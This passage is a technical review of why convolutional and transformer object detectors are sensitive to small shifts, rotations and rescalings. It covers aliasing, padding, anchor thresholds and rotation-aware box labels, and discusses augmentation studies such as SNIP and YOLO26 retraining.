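The failure of gradient search is surprising, because it is the standard way to find harmful changes to pixel values. It tries to raise the loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. The search starts from a random angle and shift, makes the small adjustment that it calculates will raise the loss fastest, and repeats. This works well if the loss climbs steadily towards a high peak, but when Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many low peaks. The search gets stuck on one of these, and after 200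 steps it had done about as much damage as a single random angle and shift.

Grid search does not depend on the shape of the loss. It is practical here because only three numbers vary, the angle and the two shifts, whereas a 299×299-pixel colour image has 268,203 values. Even ten random settings were far more effective than the gradient search. A tester who relied on gradients alone would have estimated this classifier's worst-case accuracy at about twice its real value.

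None of these figures measures how often a turn of a few degrees changes the output. The study's best evidence on this is a set of plots showing the angles at which the classifier failed on each of 50 images. The failures were scattered, not grouped at the ends of the range as they would be if errors simply became more likely with distance from upright. The classifier could be wrong at one angle, right at a larger one and wrong again beyond that. Neighbouring angles were two degrees apart, so a two-degree turn was sometimes enough to change a right answer into a wrong one.

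Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, designed a way to measure how often this happens. Their benchmark for classifiers, ImageNet-P, turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames. In some sequences the photograph slides sideways by one pixel per frame, and in others it rotates, tilts or changes size a little at each step. For a sequence of n frames, the flip probability is

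(number of frames with a different label from the frame before) / (n − 1),

averaged over all sequences. A classifier that changes its label three times in 31 frames has a flip probability of 10%. The measure shows only how stable the labels are, not whether they are correct. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the instability of the networks they tested as surprising.

### Newer classifiers and vision-language models

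The best newer classifiers are more stable, but they still change their labels after one-pixel shifts. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) cut 224×224-pixel windows out of larger images and moved each window by one pixel. A line of pixels left on one side and a new one entered on the other, as happens when a camera pans very slightly. They compared the older ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, and with OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two models trained on very large datasets.

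| Model | Label changes, random shift | Label changes, worst shift | Closest image changes, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 37.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 34.4% |

The last column is the source of the paper's claim that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the result for about 40% of images in the best models. That column concerns the representation, a list of 512 to 2,048 numbers that the network computes before it assigns a label. Shifman and Weiss found which of 1,300 images of the same class had the most similar representation, and counted a change if the shifted image led to a different match. This is a demanding test, because several images of one class may be almost equally similar and a slight change can reorder them. The result is relevant to detectors, which compute boxes and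 classes from such representations, but a different match is much less serious than a missed object.

*Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) reports that shifts of up to five pixels also altered the output scores of standard vision transformers for nearly half of the images. The share of images whose label changed may be smaller, because a score can change without changing the label.

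Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, gave vision-language models multiple-choice questions about images. For one small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, shifting the image changed 6.2% of the answers, rescaling it changed 7.9% and rotating it changed 12.2%. They consider these changes minor, though not necessarily invisible. Shifting turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right, so the net loss of accuracy was small. Larger models were more accurate, but their answers were no more stable.

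There is little evidence on recent detectors, even for shifts. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO* (2023) plots how a detector's output varies from shift to shift, on the grounds that averages such as AP hide failures in rare cases, but its experiments again used Faster R-CNN. The three detectors that Manfredi and Wang tested are also older designs, so their gaps may not apply to a current YOLO or transformer detector.

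### Neighbouring video frames

Nearby video frames often differ in small, natural ways. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, took one frame from each of 3,139 videos and paired it with up to ten frames before and ten after, all within about 0.3 seconds of it. Fast movement can change a scene a lot even in that time, so four people reviewed the pairs and discarded about a fifth, either because the label was wrong or because the object, background or blur had visibly changed.

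The researchers then compared accuracy on the chosen frames with accuracy on the worst similar frame from each video. Among 45 classifiers, the median loss was 16 percentage points on one set of videos and 10 on the other. On the first set, they also tested three detectors, two versions of Faster R-CNN and a related design, R-FCN. AP fell by 12.5 to 15.7 points, and one version of Faster R-CNN dropped from 62.8 to 48.8. When they ignored the class and scored only the boxes, AP still fell by 10.6 to 12.4 points, so the detectors were missing objects or misplacing boxes as well as mislabelling objects.

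These losses are much larger than the 3.3-point gap in AP50 between Faster R-CNN's ordinary score and its worst one-pixel score on COCO. The comparison is loose because the video test picks the worst of about 20 frames, while the one-pixel test picks the worst of 4 positions. Video frames can also differ in lighting, blur and the object's pose, as well as in position and size. Compression damage in the videos is unlikely to explain the losses, since classifiers trained on images with added noise, blur or compression lost at least as much accuracy as the others.

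The size of the effect also depends on how it is measured. An earlier study, *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (2019), found that a classifier's predictions for two frames matched less often when the frames were further apart in time. According to Shankar and colleagues, the best classifiers in that study lost only about 3% of their accuracy within 0.3 seconds. The study used a less strict measure than theirs, and nobody had checked whether the frames looked alike.

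In a running system, this instability appears as flicker, where an object's score falls below the confidence threshold in one frame and rises above it in the next. To deal with this, *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small devices, keeps an object for up to two further frames if the detector recently reported it with high confidence and then misses it. *Albireo* lists scale change as one cause of flicker, along with lighting, motion blur and partial occlusion. The rule fills short gaps in detection, but it also means the system briefly reports some objects that have gone.

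A video detector with a higher AP does not necessarily flicker less. Zhang and Wang (2016), in *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking*, proposed a separate stability measure that combines interruptions in the detection of an object, jitter in the position of the box's centre, and jitter in the box's size and proportions. They found that this measure correlated only weakly with accuracy.

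Camera movement may account for only a small part of such instability. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) measured it in drone footage, for models that label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. With one model, about 30% of pixel positions changed label between sampled frames. After the researchers used depth and camera position to match the same points in both frames, 26% still changed.

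### Tiny rotations and rescalings of detectors

There is little direct evidence on how detectors respond to tiny rotations or rescalings, as opposed to shifts. Manfredi and Wang only shifted their images. The smallest rotation was 45 degrees in the cut-and-paste experiment on COCO and 15 degrees in the test with workshop tools. The video frames contain small rotations and size changes, but these are mixed with other changes between frames.

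A tiny rotation or rescaling could plausibly alter the output because, away from the centre of the image, it mostly shifts objects by a few pixels, and shifts of that size affected RetinaNet's detections. If a camera rolls by one degree, an object 300 pixels from the centre moves by about 5 pixels, and one 30 pixels from the centre by half a pixel. Enlarging the image by 1% moves the same objects by 3 and 0.3 pixels. The object also turns or grows slightly, and the software has to interpolate new pixel values, which can blur fine detail. Nobody can yet say with confidence how much these effects add, or whether they matter in current detectors.

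## Why are convolutional detectors sensitive to rotation and scale?

Detectors are sensitive to rotation and scale for several reasons, which explain different kinds of failure. Networks shrink their feature maps in a way that makes their outputs unstable under tiny movements. The larger drops in accuracy at 45 or 90 degrees probably occur because convolution does not carry over what a network has learned at one angle to another, and because training photographs rarely show the other angles. Shrunken objects also contain less information. Researchers have tested some of these causes by removing them and measuring what changed, but they usually used shifted rather than rotated images, so the link to rotation is often supported only by argument.

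### Subsampling

A convolutional layer with a stride of 1 is equivariant to shifts, except near the edge of the image. If an object moves by one pixel, its response in the feature map moves by one position. A larger stride breaks this equivariance. Suppose a filter responds only when part of an object, such as the corner of a number plate, lies exactly at its centre. The table shows one row of the feature map for this filter and for one with a broader response. Positions are counted from 0, and a stride of 2 keeps only every other value.

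| Filter and position of the part | Full row | Values kept (positions 0, 2, 4, 6) | Sum of kept values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, part at 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Sharp, part at 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Broad, part at 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Broad, part at 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |

The sharp response disappears when the part moves by one pixel. The sum of the broad response stays the same, which is enough for many classifiers because they end with global pooling, which sums or averages each feature map over all positions.

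Azulay and Weiss give a general condition under which the sum survives. Let r(x) be the response at position x, and let xᵢ be the positions that the stride keeps. They call the response shiftable if every value can be interpolated from the kept ones:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ),

where B is a fixed weighting function. Adding up both sides over all x gives

Σₓ r(x) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ),

where K is the sum of the weights B and does not depend on where the object is. The left side is the sum over the full map, which a shift does not change, so the sum over the kept values cannot change either. By the sampling theorem, this interpolation is possible only if the finest pattern in the map spans at least two kept positions per cycle. The sharp response in the table is far too fine for that.

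Strides multiply from layer to layer. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the classifiers that Azulay and Weiss tested, their product is 60. If the feature maps are not shiftable, the network is exactly invariant only to shifts by a multiple of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is one in 60 × 60 = 3,600 possible shifts.

Signal engineers avoid aliasing by blurring a signal before they sample it. In a neural network this does not give a guarantee, because the layers also contain nonlinear steps, which can create new fine detail. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, a single bright pixel gives the values 0, 4, 4, 0 after blurring and sampling, and 1, 6, 1, 0 after it moves by one position. Both sum to 8. If the next step subtracts 5 and sets negative results to zero, the sums become 0 and 1. (The paper prints 6 for the second sum, which omits the subtraction, but the conclusion is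 the same.)

A detector scores each position separately, so its score can change even when the sum of the responses doesn't. In the last row of the table, it would receive two responses of 0.5 instead of one of 1, and its final score could fall below the confidence threshold.

Two interventions show that subsampling causes instability under shifts. Azulay and Weiss trained a small classifier without any subsampling on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images. The classifier's predicted labels never changed when they moved the image, even at object sizes it had not seen in training, and its accuracy was roughly 80%, about the same as a version with subsampling. Manfredi and Wang added blurring to the downsampling layers of the detector Faster R-CNN, which reduced the gap between its best and worst scores under one-pixel shifts only from 6.4 points of AP50 to 4.6.

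The aliasing argument also applies to small rotations and size changes, which shift objects slightly. It does not explain the large accuracy losses at 90 degrees, because a quarter turn of a square image can map the positions kept by downsampling exactly onto each other, so aliasing need not affect the output.

### One filter for each angle and size

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so a filter that responds to a wheel in one corner of the image also responds to it in the others. The layer does not apply rotated or resized copies of those weights. For example, a 3×3 filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1 in each row gives a response of 3 on a vertical edge with dark pixels (0) on the left and bright pixels (1) on the right. If the image turns by 90 degrees, the edge becomes horizontal, all three pixels in each row are equal, and the response is zero. The network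 needs a second filter for horizontal edges, and later layers need filters for each arrangement of edges that makes up an object.

A network can learn these filters if its training images contain the patterns. Ordinary photographs contain edges in every direction but rarely contain upside-down chairs. This would explain why the classifiers Abbas and Deny tested failed on rotated objects even though every visible part was familiar.

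Detectors have to learn a wide range of object scales. In *An Analysis of Scale Invariance in Object Detection*, Singh and Davis (2017) measured object size relative to image size. In COCO, the smallest tenth of objects are below 0.024 and the largest tenth are above 0.472, so the two thresholds differ by a factor of almost 20.

Singh and Davis (2018) tested whether the wide range of object sizes makes learning harder. They trained a two-stage detector on photographs shown at several resolutions and measured its average precision (AP) on objects smaller than 32×32 pixels. It scored 19.5 when trained on all objects, and 21.4 when training left out objects that appeared far larger or smaller than those in the classifier's original training images. The second method also discards boxes of unsuitable size during testing, which may account for some of the gain, but the result supports the view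 that one set of filters works poorly for all sizes at once.

The same experiment also showed that learning partly transfers between sizes. When Singh and Davis removed all objects larger than 80 pixels from the detector's training at a single high resolution, its AP on small objects fell from 19.9 to 16.4. The large objects had evidently provided examples of poses and appearances that helped it detect small ones.

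### Padding and absolute position

At the edge of an image, part of a filter lies outside the picture. Most networks fill the missing positions with zeros (zero padding), which gives them a way to use an object's absolute position. For example, if a filter responds two pixels above and to the left of a bright dot, the response falls outside the map and is lost when the dot is in the top left corner, but remains when the dot is anywhere else. In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) trained a network with this kind of layer to classify perfectly whether an identical patch was in the top left or bottom right corner. A deeper network, ResNet-18, could still do so when the patch was 128 pixels from the border, further than any pixel in a standard 224×224 image is from its nearest border.

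Kayhan and van Gemert tested whether networks use position when the task does not require it. They trained small classifiers to tell whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In training, one order always appeared near the top of the image and the other near the bottom. When they swapped the two heights in the test images, accuracy with zero padding fell from 99.8% to 8.4%. With circular padding, which continues the image from its opposite edge, accuracy was 73.7% whether or not the heights were swapped. Circular padding therefore removed the dependence on position but lowered accuracy on images with the original heights.

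In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) traced the failures of an SSD traffic-light detector to zero padding. The detector found a clearly visible light in one video frame and missed it in the next. The light scored only 7% when it lay in a certain horizontal band of the image, but moving the whole image up or down made it detectable again. When given an image of zeros, the detector produced lines near the borders of its feature maps, and these lines raised the background score within the band. After the researchers replaced the zeros in the padding with mirrored values, the detector found lights in the band too. Its scores still varied in a regular pattern, which they attribute to the spacing of the anchors.

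Padding can also be uneven. Suppose a row of 224 positions is padded with one zero at each end. A filter three positions wide with a stride of 2 starts on the left-hand zero but stops just short of the right-hand one. In networks trained at this size, filters cover more zeros at the top and left, and Alsallakh and colleagues found lopsided filters in these networks. When they retrained five classifiers at 225×225 pixels, where the padding is even, the filters became more symmetrical and accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

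Convolutional networks commonly seem to use padding as a source of position information. *Padding Aware Neurons* estimates that at least 1.5 to 3% of the filters in deep convolutional networks specialise in detecting padding, and *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) reports that zero padding supplies more position information than mirrored, repeated or circular padding. Blurring against aliasing does not remove this information. In *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?* (Lee, Yang and Wang, 2020), a simple classifier predicted from ResNet-50's output whether an object was in the left or right half of the image. Its accuracy was 99.2% with the original network and 99.0% with anti-aliasing filters added.

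These experiments moved objects without rotating them. A rolling camera also moves objects in the image, so it can shift them into a blind spot. The lopsided filters might add to the effect if they respond differently to an object and its upside-down copy.

### Thresholds in the detector

Detectors also contain rules with sharp cut-offs, where a small change in a box can have a large effect. One such rule determines which anchors are trained to report an object. *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection* (Lin, Dollár et al., 2016) counts an anchor as positive if its IoU with an object exceeds 0.7 or if it overlaps that object more than any other anchor does. It counts an anchor as background if its IoU with every object is below 0.3, and leaves the remaining anchors out of training. Suppose an object and an anchor both measure 32×32 pixels. If they are offset horizontally by 5 pixels,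 their IoU is 27/37, or 0.73. At 6 pixels it is 26/38, or 0.68, and the anchor is no longer positive unless it is the best match.

Rotation also changes the matching. For a rectangular object 32 pixels wide and 96 tall, the best anchor in this design measures about 45×91 pixels and can reach an IoU of 0.68. When the object turns by 45 degrees, its upright box becomes a square of about 91 pixels. That size is about halfway between the 64-pixel and 128-pixel anchors, and no anchor can exceed an IoU of 0.5.

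The detector matches anchors to objects only during training, but the scores it learns change quickly between neighbouring positions. Manfredi and Wang suspected that the coarse grid of output positions makes these changes more abrupt. They modified CenterNet to make predictions at every pixel instead of every fourth, but its gap in AP50 fell only from 8.1 to 7.6 points, so the coarse grid is at most a minor cause in that detector. CenterNet has no anchors, so the test does not measure how much anchor matching contributes in other detectors.

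Many newer detectors use points instead of anchor boxes, and only points inside an object's box can become positive examples. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, point out that a very small box may contain no point at all. If the points lie at 4, 12, 20 and so on, a box from 1 to 7 contains one, but a box from 5 to 11 contains none, so its object contributes nothing to training. YOLO26 enlarges such boxes only while selecting points. The example shows that the rule excludes some small objects from training, but not how many objects the detector later misses as a result.

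Another cut-off decides, in two-stage detectors with several feature maps, which map handles an object. For a box of width w and height h, Lin and colleagues choose the level

k = ⌊4 + log₂(√(wh) / 224)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Levels 2 to 5 have strides of 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels. A box of 113×113 pixels gives 3.01 and goes to level 3, while one of 111×111 gives 2.99 and goes to level 2. Shrinking the object by less than 2% therefore makes the detector classify it from a different feature map. Rotation can do the same. An upright box of 140×70 pixels belongs to level 2, but if a rectangular object of that size turns by 45 degrees, its box grows to about 148×148 pixels and moves to level 3.

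PyTorch's library of vision models includes the same formula. Crossing the boundary may do little harm, because the layers that classify the object use the same weights at every level. Lin and colleagues found that separate weights gave similar accuracy, and concluded that the levels contain similar kinds of features. Detectors can also avoid the sharp boundary. *Feedback RoI Features Improve Aerial Object Detection* (2023) combines features from several levels, giving more weight to those closest to the object's size, and *Density-based Object Detection in Crowded Scenes* (2025) replaces the fixed assignment in training with a penalty that grows with the distance between levels. Size assignment is a plausible but undemonstrated cause of failures under rescaling.

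Non-maximum suppression can remove correct boxes when objects turn. Suppose two ships are moored side by side, each 120 pixels long and 20 wide, with centres 24 pixels apart. When they lie horizontally, their upright boxes do not overlap. At 45 degrees, each box is a square with 99-pixel sides, and the two boxes have an IoU of 0.52. If the suppression threshold is 0.5, the detector deletes one ship's box even if it found both ships perfectly. Boxes that turn with the object avoid this problem.

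But suppression cannot be the main cause of the one-pixel instability. CenterNet keeps local peaks in a score map instead of comparing overlapping boxes, and it was the least stable of the three detectors that Manfredi and Wang tested.

### Upright and centred photographs

A network could in principle learn to tolerate changes in rotation and scale, but ordinary photographs rarely require it to. People usually hold the camera level and put the subject near the centre. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes of the dogs in ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers and found that almost all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face. A classifier can label these close-ups correctly while tolerating only a small range of positions and sizes, and training on them rarely penalises errors it would make on a small terrier in a corner.

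Many detectors begin as classifiers trained on ImageNet, which adds a mismatch in scale. Singh and Davis found that the median object's size relative to the image is 0.554 in ImageNet and 0.106 in COCO, so a COCO detector starts with filters trained on objects about five times as large.

This bias can combine with the use of absolute position. If sofas are always at the bottom of the picture and sky is always at the top, a network can use height in the image as evidence for the class. Rolling the camera by 180 degrees then makes this evidence misleading for every object.

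Manfredi and Wang tried to isolate the bias by using DOTA's aerial images, which have no usual subject or upright direction. The one-pixel gaps were only somewhat smaller on DOTA than on COCO, so they concluded that the bias is not a major factor in sensitivity to shifts. However, the two datasets also differ in their classes and object sizes, so the comparison does not cleanly isolate the bias. It also provides little evidence about rotation, where the bias in ordinary photographs is much stronger.

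### Fewer pixels on a smaller object

Shrinking an object also removes information. A pedestrian 80 pixels tall and 30 wide covers 2,400 pixels, but only 24 at a tenth of that height and width. Coat stripes that repeated every 6 pixels would then repeat every 0.6, too fine for the pixel grid to record. If two objects of different classes produce the same few pixels, no detector can tell them apart from those pixels alone, though the surroundings may help. A quarter turn loses no information because it only rearranges the pixels. Enlarging an object doesn't remove information either, which fits the finding that detectors lost no accuracy on enlarged objects in COCO.

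Singh and Davis measured the effect by reducing ImageNet photographs to between 48 and 128 pixels a side, enlarging them to 224, and classifying them with a ResNet-101 trained on sharp images. Accuracy fell steadily as the resolution decreased. Further training on blurred images improved accuracy, so some of the loss came from the lack of such images in the original training.

The network's design can discard some of the information left in a shrunken image. The standard ResNet-101 halves the resolution twice in its first steps, which can remove most of the signal from a small object. A version without this early reduction, trained on 48-pixel images, did much better. Enlarging the images and training the standard network further worked better still. Better design and training can therefore recover part of the loss from shrinking, but they cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded.

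### Do attention-based detectors escape these causes?

Transformer-based detectors avoid some of the cut-offs. Jocher and colleagues describe how models in the DETR family match each object to a single prediction during training, so they need neither anchors nor non-maximum suppression.

A vision transformer still subsamples, because it first cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, which amounts to a convolution with a large stride. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* identifies this step as one source of sensitivity to shifts and the positional encoding as another. Attention across the whole image is equivariant to shifts. But attention alone ignores the order of the patches, as *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) explains, so the network needs the encoding. The encoding gives the network each patch's position directly, whereas a convolutional network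 has to infer it from the padding.

An experiment that changed model architecture supports this account for shifts in position. In *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant*, Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023) redesigned the patches, attention, patch merging and positional encoding in four transformers, which made their predictions completely consistent when images were shifted. They tested classification and the labelling of individual pixels, but not detection.

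A quarter turn of a square image moves a transformer detector's patches to new places and rotates the content of each one. Like a convolutional filter, the weights that convert patches into numbers are the same for every patch but have no rotated copies. Transformer detectors also learn from the same upright photographs as convolutional detectors, so it is unsurprising that rotation harmed both about equally in the COCO experiment. Both also lose the same detail when objects shrink.

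## Does training on rotated and resized images solve the problem?

Adding rotated and resized copies of the training images, known as augmentation, makes detectors less sensitive to rotation and scale but does not solve the problem. It helps mainly with the angles, sizes and kinds of image that the training covered, and it can raise average accuracy while leaving worst-case accuracy almost unchanged. Rotating a training image also requires working out where the new boxes belong, a difficulty specific to detection.

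### Where does the new box go?

When a training image turns, a classifier's label needs no correction, but a detector's boxes do, and the old boxes do not record the shapes on which the correct new ones depend. The usual method is to rotate the old box and draw a new upright box around its four corners. If the old box has width w and height h and turns by an angle a, the new one measures

width = w|cos a| + h|sin a|

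height = w|sin a| + h|cos a|.

This box always contains the object, but it is too large unless the object reaches the corners of the old box. For an ellipse that just fits inside the old box, the true upright box after the rotation measures

width = √(w² cos² a + h² sin² a)

height = √(w² sin² a + h² cos² a).

The table compares the two for an elliptical object with an original box of 100 by 40 pixels.

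| Angle | Box around the old corners | True box | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3° | 102 × 45 | 100 × 40 | 0.87 |
| 10° | 105 × 57 | 99 × 43 | 0.71 |
| 30° | 107 × 85 | 89 × 61 | 0.60 |
| 45° | 99 × 99 | 76 × 76 | 0.59 |
| 90° | 40 × 100 | 40 × 100 | 1.00 |

After a 30-degree rotation, the label covers 67% more area than the true box, so training on it teaches the detector to draw boxes that are too big. Even at 10 degrees, the label would overlap the true box too little to count as correct under AP75. Quarter turns cause no error because the rotated corners still form an upright box.

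No formula that uses only the old box can be right for every object. Suppose a pen lies along one diagonal of the 100 by 40 box. Turning it 30 degrees one way gives a new box of 67 by 85 pixels, and turning it 30 degrees the other way gives one of 107 by 15. The old box is the same whichever diagonal the pen lies on, so it isn't enough to determine which new box is correct for a given turn.

### Training with better boxes

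In *Towards Rotation Invariance in Object Detection*, Kalra, Stoppi and colleagues (2021) looked for the best way to estimate an object's upright box after rotation when the object's shape is unknown. They generated random shapes that touched each side of a box once, rotated them, and found the true upright box of each. They then searched for the single shape whose upright box after rotation had the highest average IoU with these true boxes, over many angles and box proportions. The search started from the full rectangle and converged on the ellipse that just fits inside the original box.

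The ellipse is a compromise, since its boxes had an average IoU of only about 0.73 with those of the random shapes and are too small for objects that fill the corners. For a rectangular sign of 100 by 40 pixels rotated by 30 degrees, the ellipse gives the 89 by 61 box, but the true box is 107 by 85, so the IoU is again 0.60.

Kalra and colleagues therefore also changed the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Part of a detector's loss measures how far its predicted box is from the label. In their version, this part switches off once the IoU between the prediction and the label reaches a threshold that depends on the rotation angle θ:

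C(θ) = 1 − (1 − cos 4θ) / (2(1 − cos 4δ)),

with a minimum of 0.5. The setting δ is the angle at which the threshold falls to 0.5. The best value on COCO was 10 degrees, which gives a threshold of 1 for upright images, 0.87 at 5 degrees, and 0.5 from 10 to 80 degrees. The detector thus learns precise boxes from images that are nearly upright, where the labels are reliable, and needs to match the doubtful labels only roughly. (One sentence in the paper states the rule the other way round, but that version would switch off box training on upright images.)

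They tested these ideas by training RetinaNet on rotated COCO photographs. The training angles followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 degrees, so about two thirds of the images were rotated by less than 15 degrees and about one in twenty by more than 30. For testing, they rotated whole photographs and computed the true boxes from COCO's object outlines. The table shows AP, averaged over IoU thresholds, at four test angles.

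| Training labels | 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the old corners | 35.2 | 28.4 | 22.3 | 18.5 |
| Random choice among the possible boxes | 37.4 | 35.6 | 32.2 | 28.3 |
| Ellipse | 38.2 | 36.8 | 33.6 | 30.0 |
| Ellipse and modified loss | 39.3 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 32.7 |

The usual labels did worst at every angle. At 30 degrees, even a box drawn at random from those that some shape could produce did about 10 points better. This is probably because random errors partly cancel out, while the usual method's errors always make the box too large.

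Much of the damage is to the placement of the boxes rather than the detector's ability to find objects. On a set of photographs of transparent objects in bins, rotation training with the usual labels left AP50 at 79.1 but reduced AP75 from 54.3 to 28.5. Ellipse labels with the modified loss raised AP75 to 56.8. These test images were not rotated, so the wrong labels had harmed performance on ordinary images as well. A user who saw AP fall after rotation training with standard software could easily conclude that rotation training does not work, when the labels caused the drop.

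With the better labels and loss, AP still fell by 17% between 0 and 30 degrees, compared with 48% for the usual method. Kalra and colleagues report that training on boxes computed from the objects' true outlines gave nearly the same AP50, so labels no longer seem to be the main obstacle to finding the objects. The small number of training images near 30 degrees may explain part of the remaining drop. They tested no other mix of training angles, so it is unclear how much a wider range would help.

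Where a data set includes outlines, rotating the outline and drawing a new box around it avoids the guesswork. Rotatable boxes avoid it too.

### Training at several sizes

Resizing an image avoids this label problem because every box scales by the same factor as the image. However, training at more image sizes also widens the range of object sizes that one network has to learn. Singh and Davis measured this trade-off by training the same detector in five ways and comparing the results on small COCO objects. They enlarged the test photographs to about 1,400 pixels on the shorter side.

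| Shorter side of the training images | Objects used in training | AP on small objects |
|---|---|---|
| 800 pixels | All | 19.6 |
| 1,400 pixels | All | 19.9 |
| 1,400 pixels | Up to 80 pixels in the original photograph | 16.4 |
| Several sizes | All | 19.5 |
| Several sizes | Those of suitable size at each resolution | 21.4 |

Training at the test resolution scored only 0.3 points higher than training at 800 pixels. Singh and Davis explain that the larger images helped with small objects but made medium and large objects too big to classify correctly. Leaving out the medium and large objects hurt performance more than it helped, because they made up about 30% of the training examples.

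Ordinary multi-scale training, the fourth row, trains the network on each photograph at randomly chosen resolutions. The network therefore gets every object at several sizes, but some are extreme, such as a bus that fills an enlarged image or a cup that almost disappears in a shrunken one. The benefit of the variety and the harm from the extreme sizes seem to have cancelled out.

The last row is the method that Singh and Davis propose, called Scale Normalization for Image Pyramids (SNIP). An image pyramid is a set of copies of one image at different resolutions. SNIP trains on three copies but uses each object only in those where its size is close to that of the objects in the classifier's original training:

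| Shorter side of the copy | Object sizes used, in pixels of the original photograph |
|---|---|
| 1,400 | 0 to 80 |
| 800 | 40 to 160 |
| 480 | 120 and above |

In a photograph whose shorter side is 480 pixels, one object might be 30 pixels across and another 300. SNIP trains on the small object only in the largest copy, where it measures about 88 pixels, and on the large object only in the smallest copy, where it still measures 300. Both objects remain training examples, but the network must handle a size ratio of about 3.4 between them instead of 10. In use, the detector processes all three copies, discards boxes whose size does not suit the copy they came from, and merges the rest.

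A second comparison separates the effect of training at several resolutions from that of testing at several resolutions. A detector trained and tested at one resolution reached an AP of 16.3 on small objects and 47.6 on large ones. Testing at several resolutions raised these values to 19.5 and 48.5. Adding ordinary multi-scale training did not improve this detector further, since AP stayed at 19.5 on small objects and fell to 47.3 on large ones, whereas SNIP reached 21.4 and 50.1.

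These figures, like all AP values by object size, are measured on different objects in each size group, so they do not show how the detector would respond to a single object as a camera approaches it.

SNIP is also slow because the detector has to process several large copies of every image. In *Scale Normalized Image Pyramids with AutoFocus for Object Detection*, Singh, Najibi and colleagues (2021) processed only the parts of each copy likely to contain objects, which made training up to 3 times faster and detection 2.5 to 5 times faster.

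Singh and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most detectors use less computation by processing the image at one resolution and using feature maps of different resolutions for objects of different sizes. Random resizing during training is common, while testing at several resolutions is optional. They argue that the feature maps cannot fully replace larger images, because the high-resolution maps come from early layers that recognise only fairly simple patterns. RetinaNet uses such maps, yet it scored an AP of 37.8 on images with a shorter side of 800 pixels and 31.9 at 400 pixels.

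YOLO26M, from 2026, still broadly follows this approach. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained it at an input size of 640 pixels with Ultralytics software, whose default settings randomly resize training images but do not rotate them. In their cut-and-paste test, the model's relative AP (rAUC, where 1 means no loss) was 0.815 for shrunken objects and 0.594 for rotated ones. This difference is consistent with these settings, although rotation and shrinking also differ in other ways.

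### Adding rotated objects to the training set

Zlotnikov and colleagues then tested whether training on the same kinds of change would reduce these losses. They retrained YOLO26M several times on COCO's 118,000 training photographs, each time adding about 11,000 images (about 9% more) with one kind of change. For the rotation run, they turned one object in each added image by 45, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. They tested each detector on changed versions of 990 photographs kept out of training.

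| Change, in both the extra images and the test | rAUC without the extra images | rAUC with them |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.594 | 0.823 |
| Shrinking | 0.815 | 0.935 |
| Enlarging | 1.098 | 1.071 |

The extra images removed more than half of the loss from rotation and almost two thirds of the loss from shrinking. Since the network's design stayed the same, this is good evidence that much of the original loss came from gaps in the training set. The detector trained without the extra images also scored close to the 0.61 of Ultralytics' released version, so the baseline was not unusually weak.

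However, the training and test angles were identical, so the result does not show how the detector would handle an object at other angles, such as 20 or 135 degrees. A system on a drone would encounter objects at every angle. The extra training images and the test images were also made by the same process of cutting, filling and pasting, so the detector could have learned to recognise traces of that process. This is probably a minor factor, because detectors trained on pasted objects that were shrunk, enlarged or moved scored only 0.62 to 0.66 on rotation.

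The reported gains on unchanged photographs are harder to interpret. AP50 rose from 0.877 for the detector trained without extra images to between 0.888 and 0.904 for those trained with them. Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that training on changed images improves detectors in general, but the baseline did not receive 11,000 extra images as the other detectors did. It also had about 9% fewer training steps, because it made the same number of passes through a smaller set. They argue that more images from the same data set would not have helped without the changes. Adding 11,000 repeated, unchanged photographs to the baseline's training set would have tested this directly.

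Other details add to the doubt. The best detector on unchanged photographs was trained on objects in front of random noise. These images have little in common with images of rotated objects, so the kind of change made to the training images may not have mattered much. Each detector was also trained only once, and differences of one or two points can arise by chance. The paper is inconsistent about whether the extra images came from COCO's training or validation photographs. If they came from the validation set, the improved detectors were also trained on scenes that the baseline was not.

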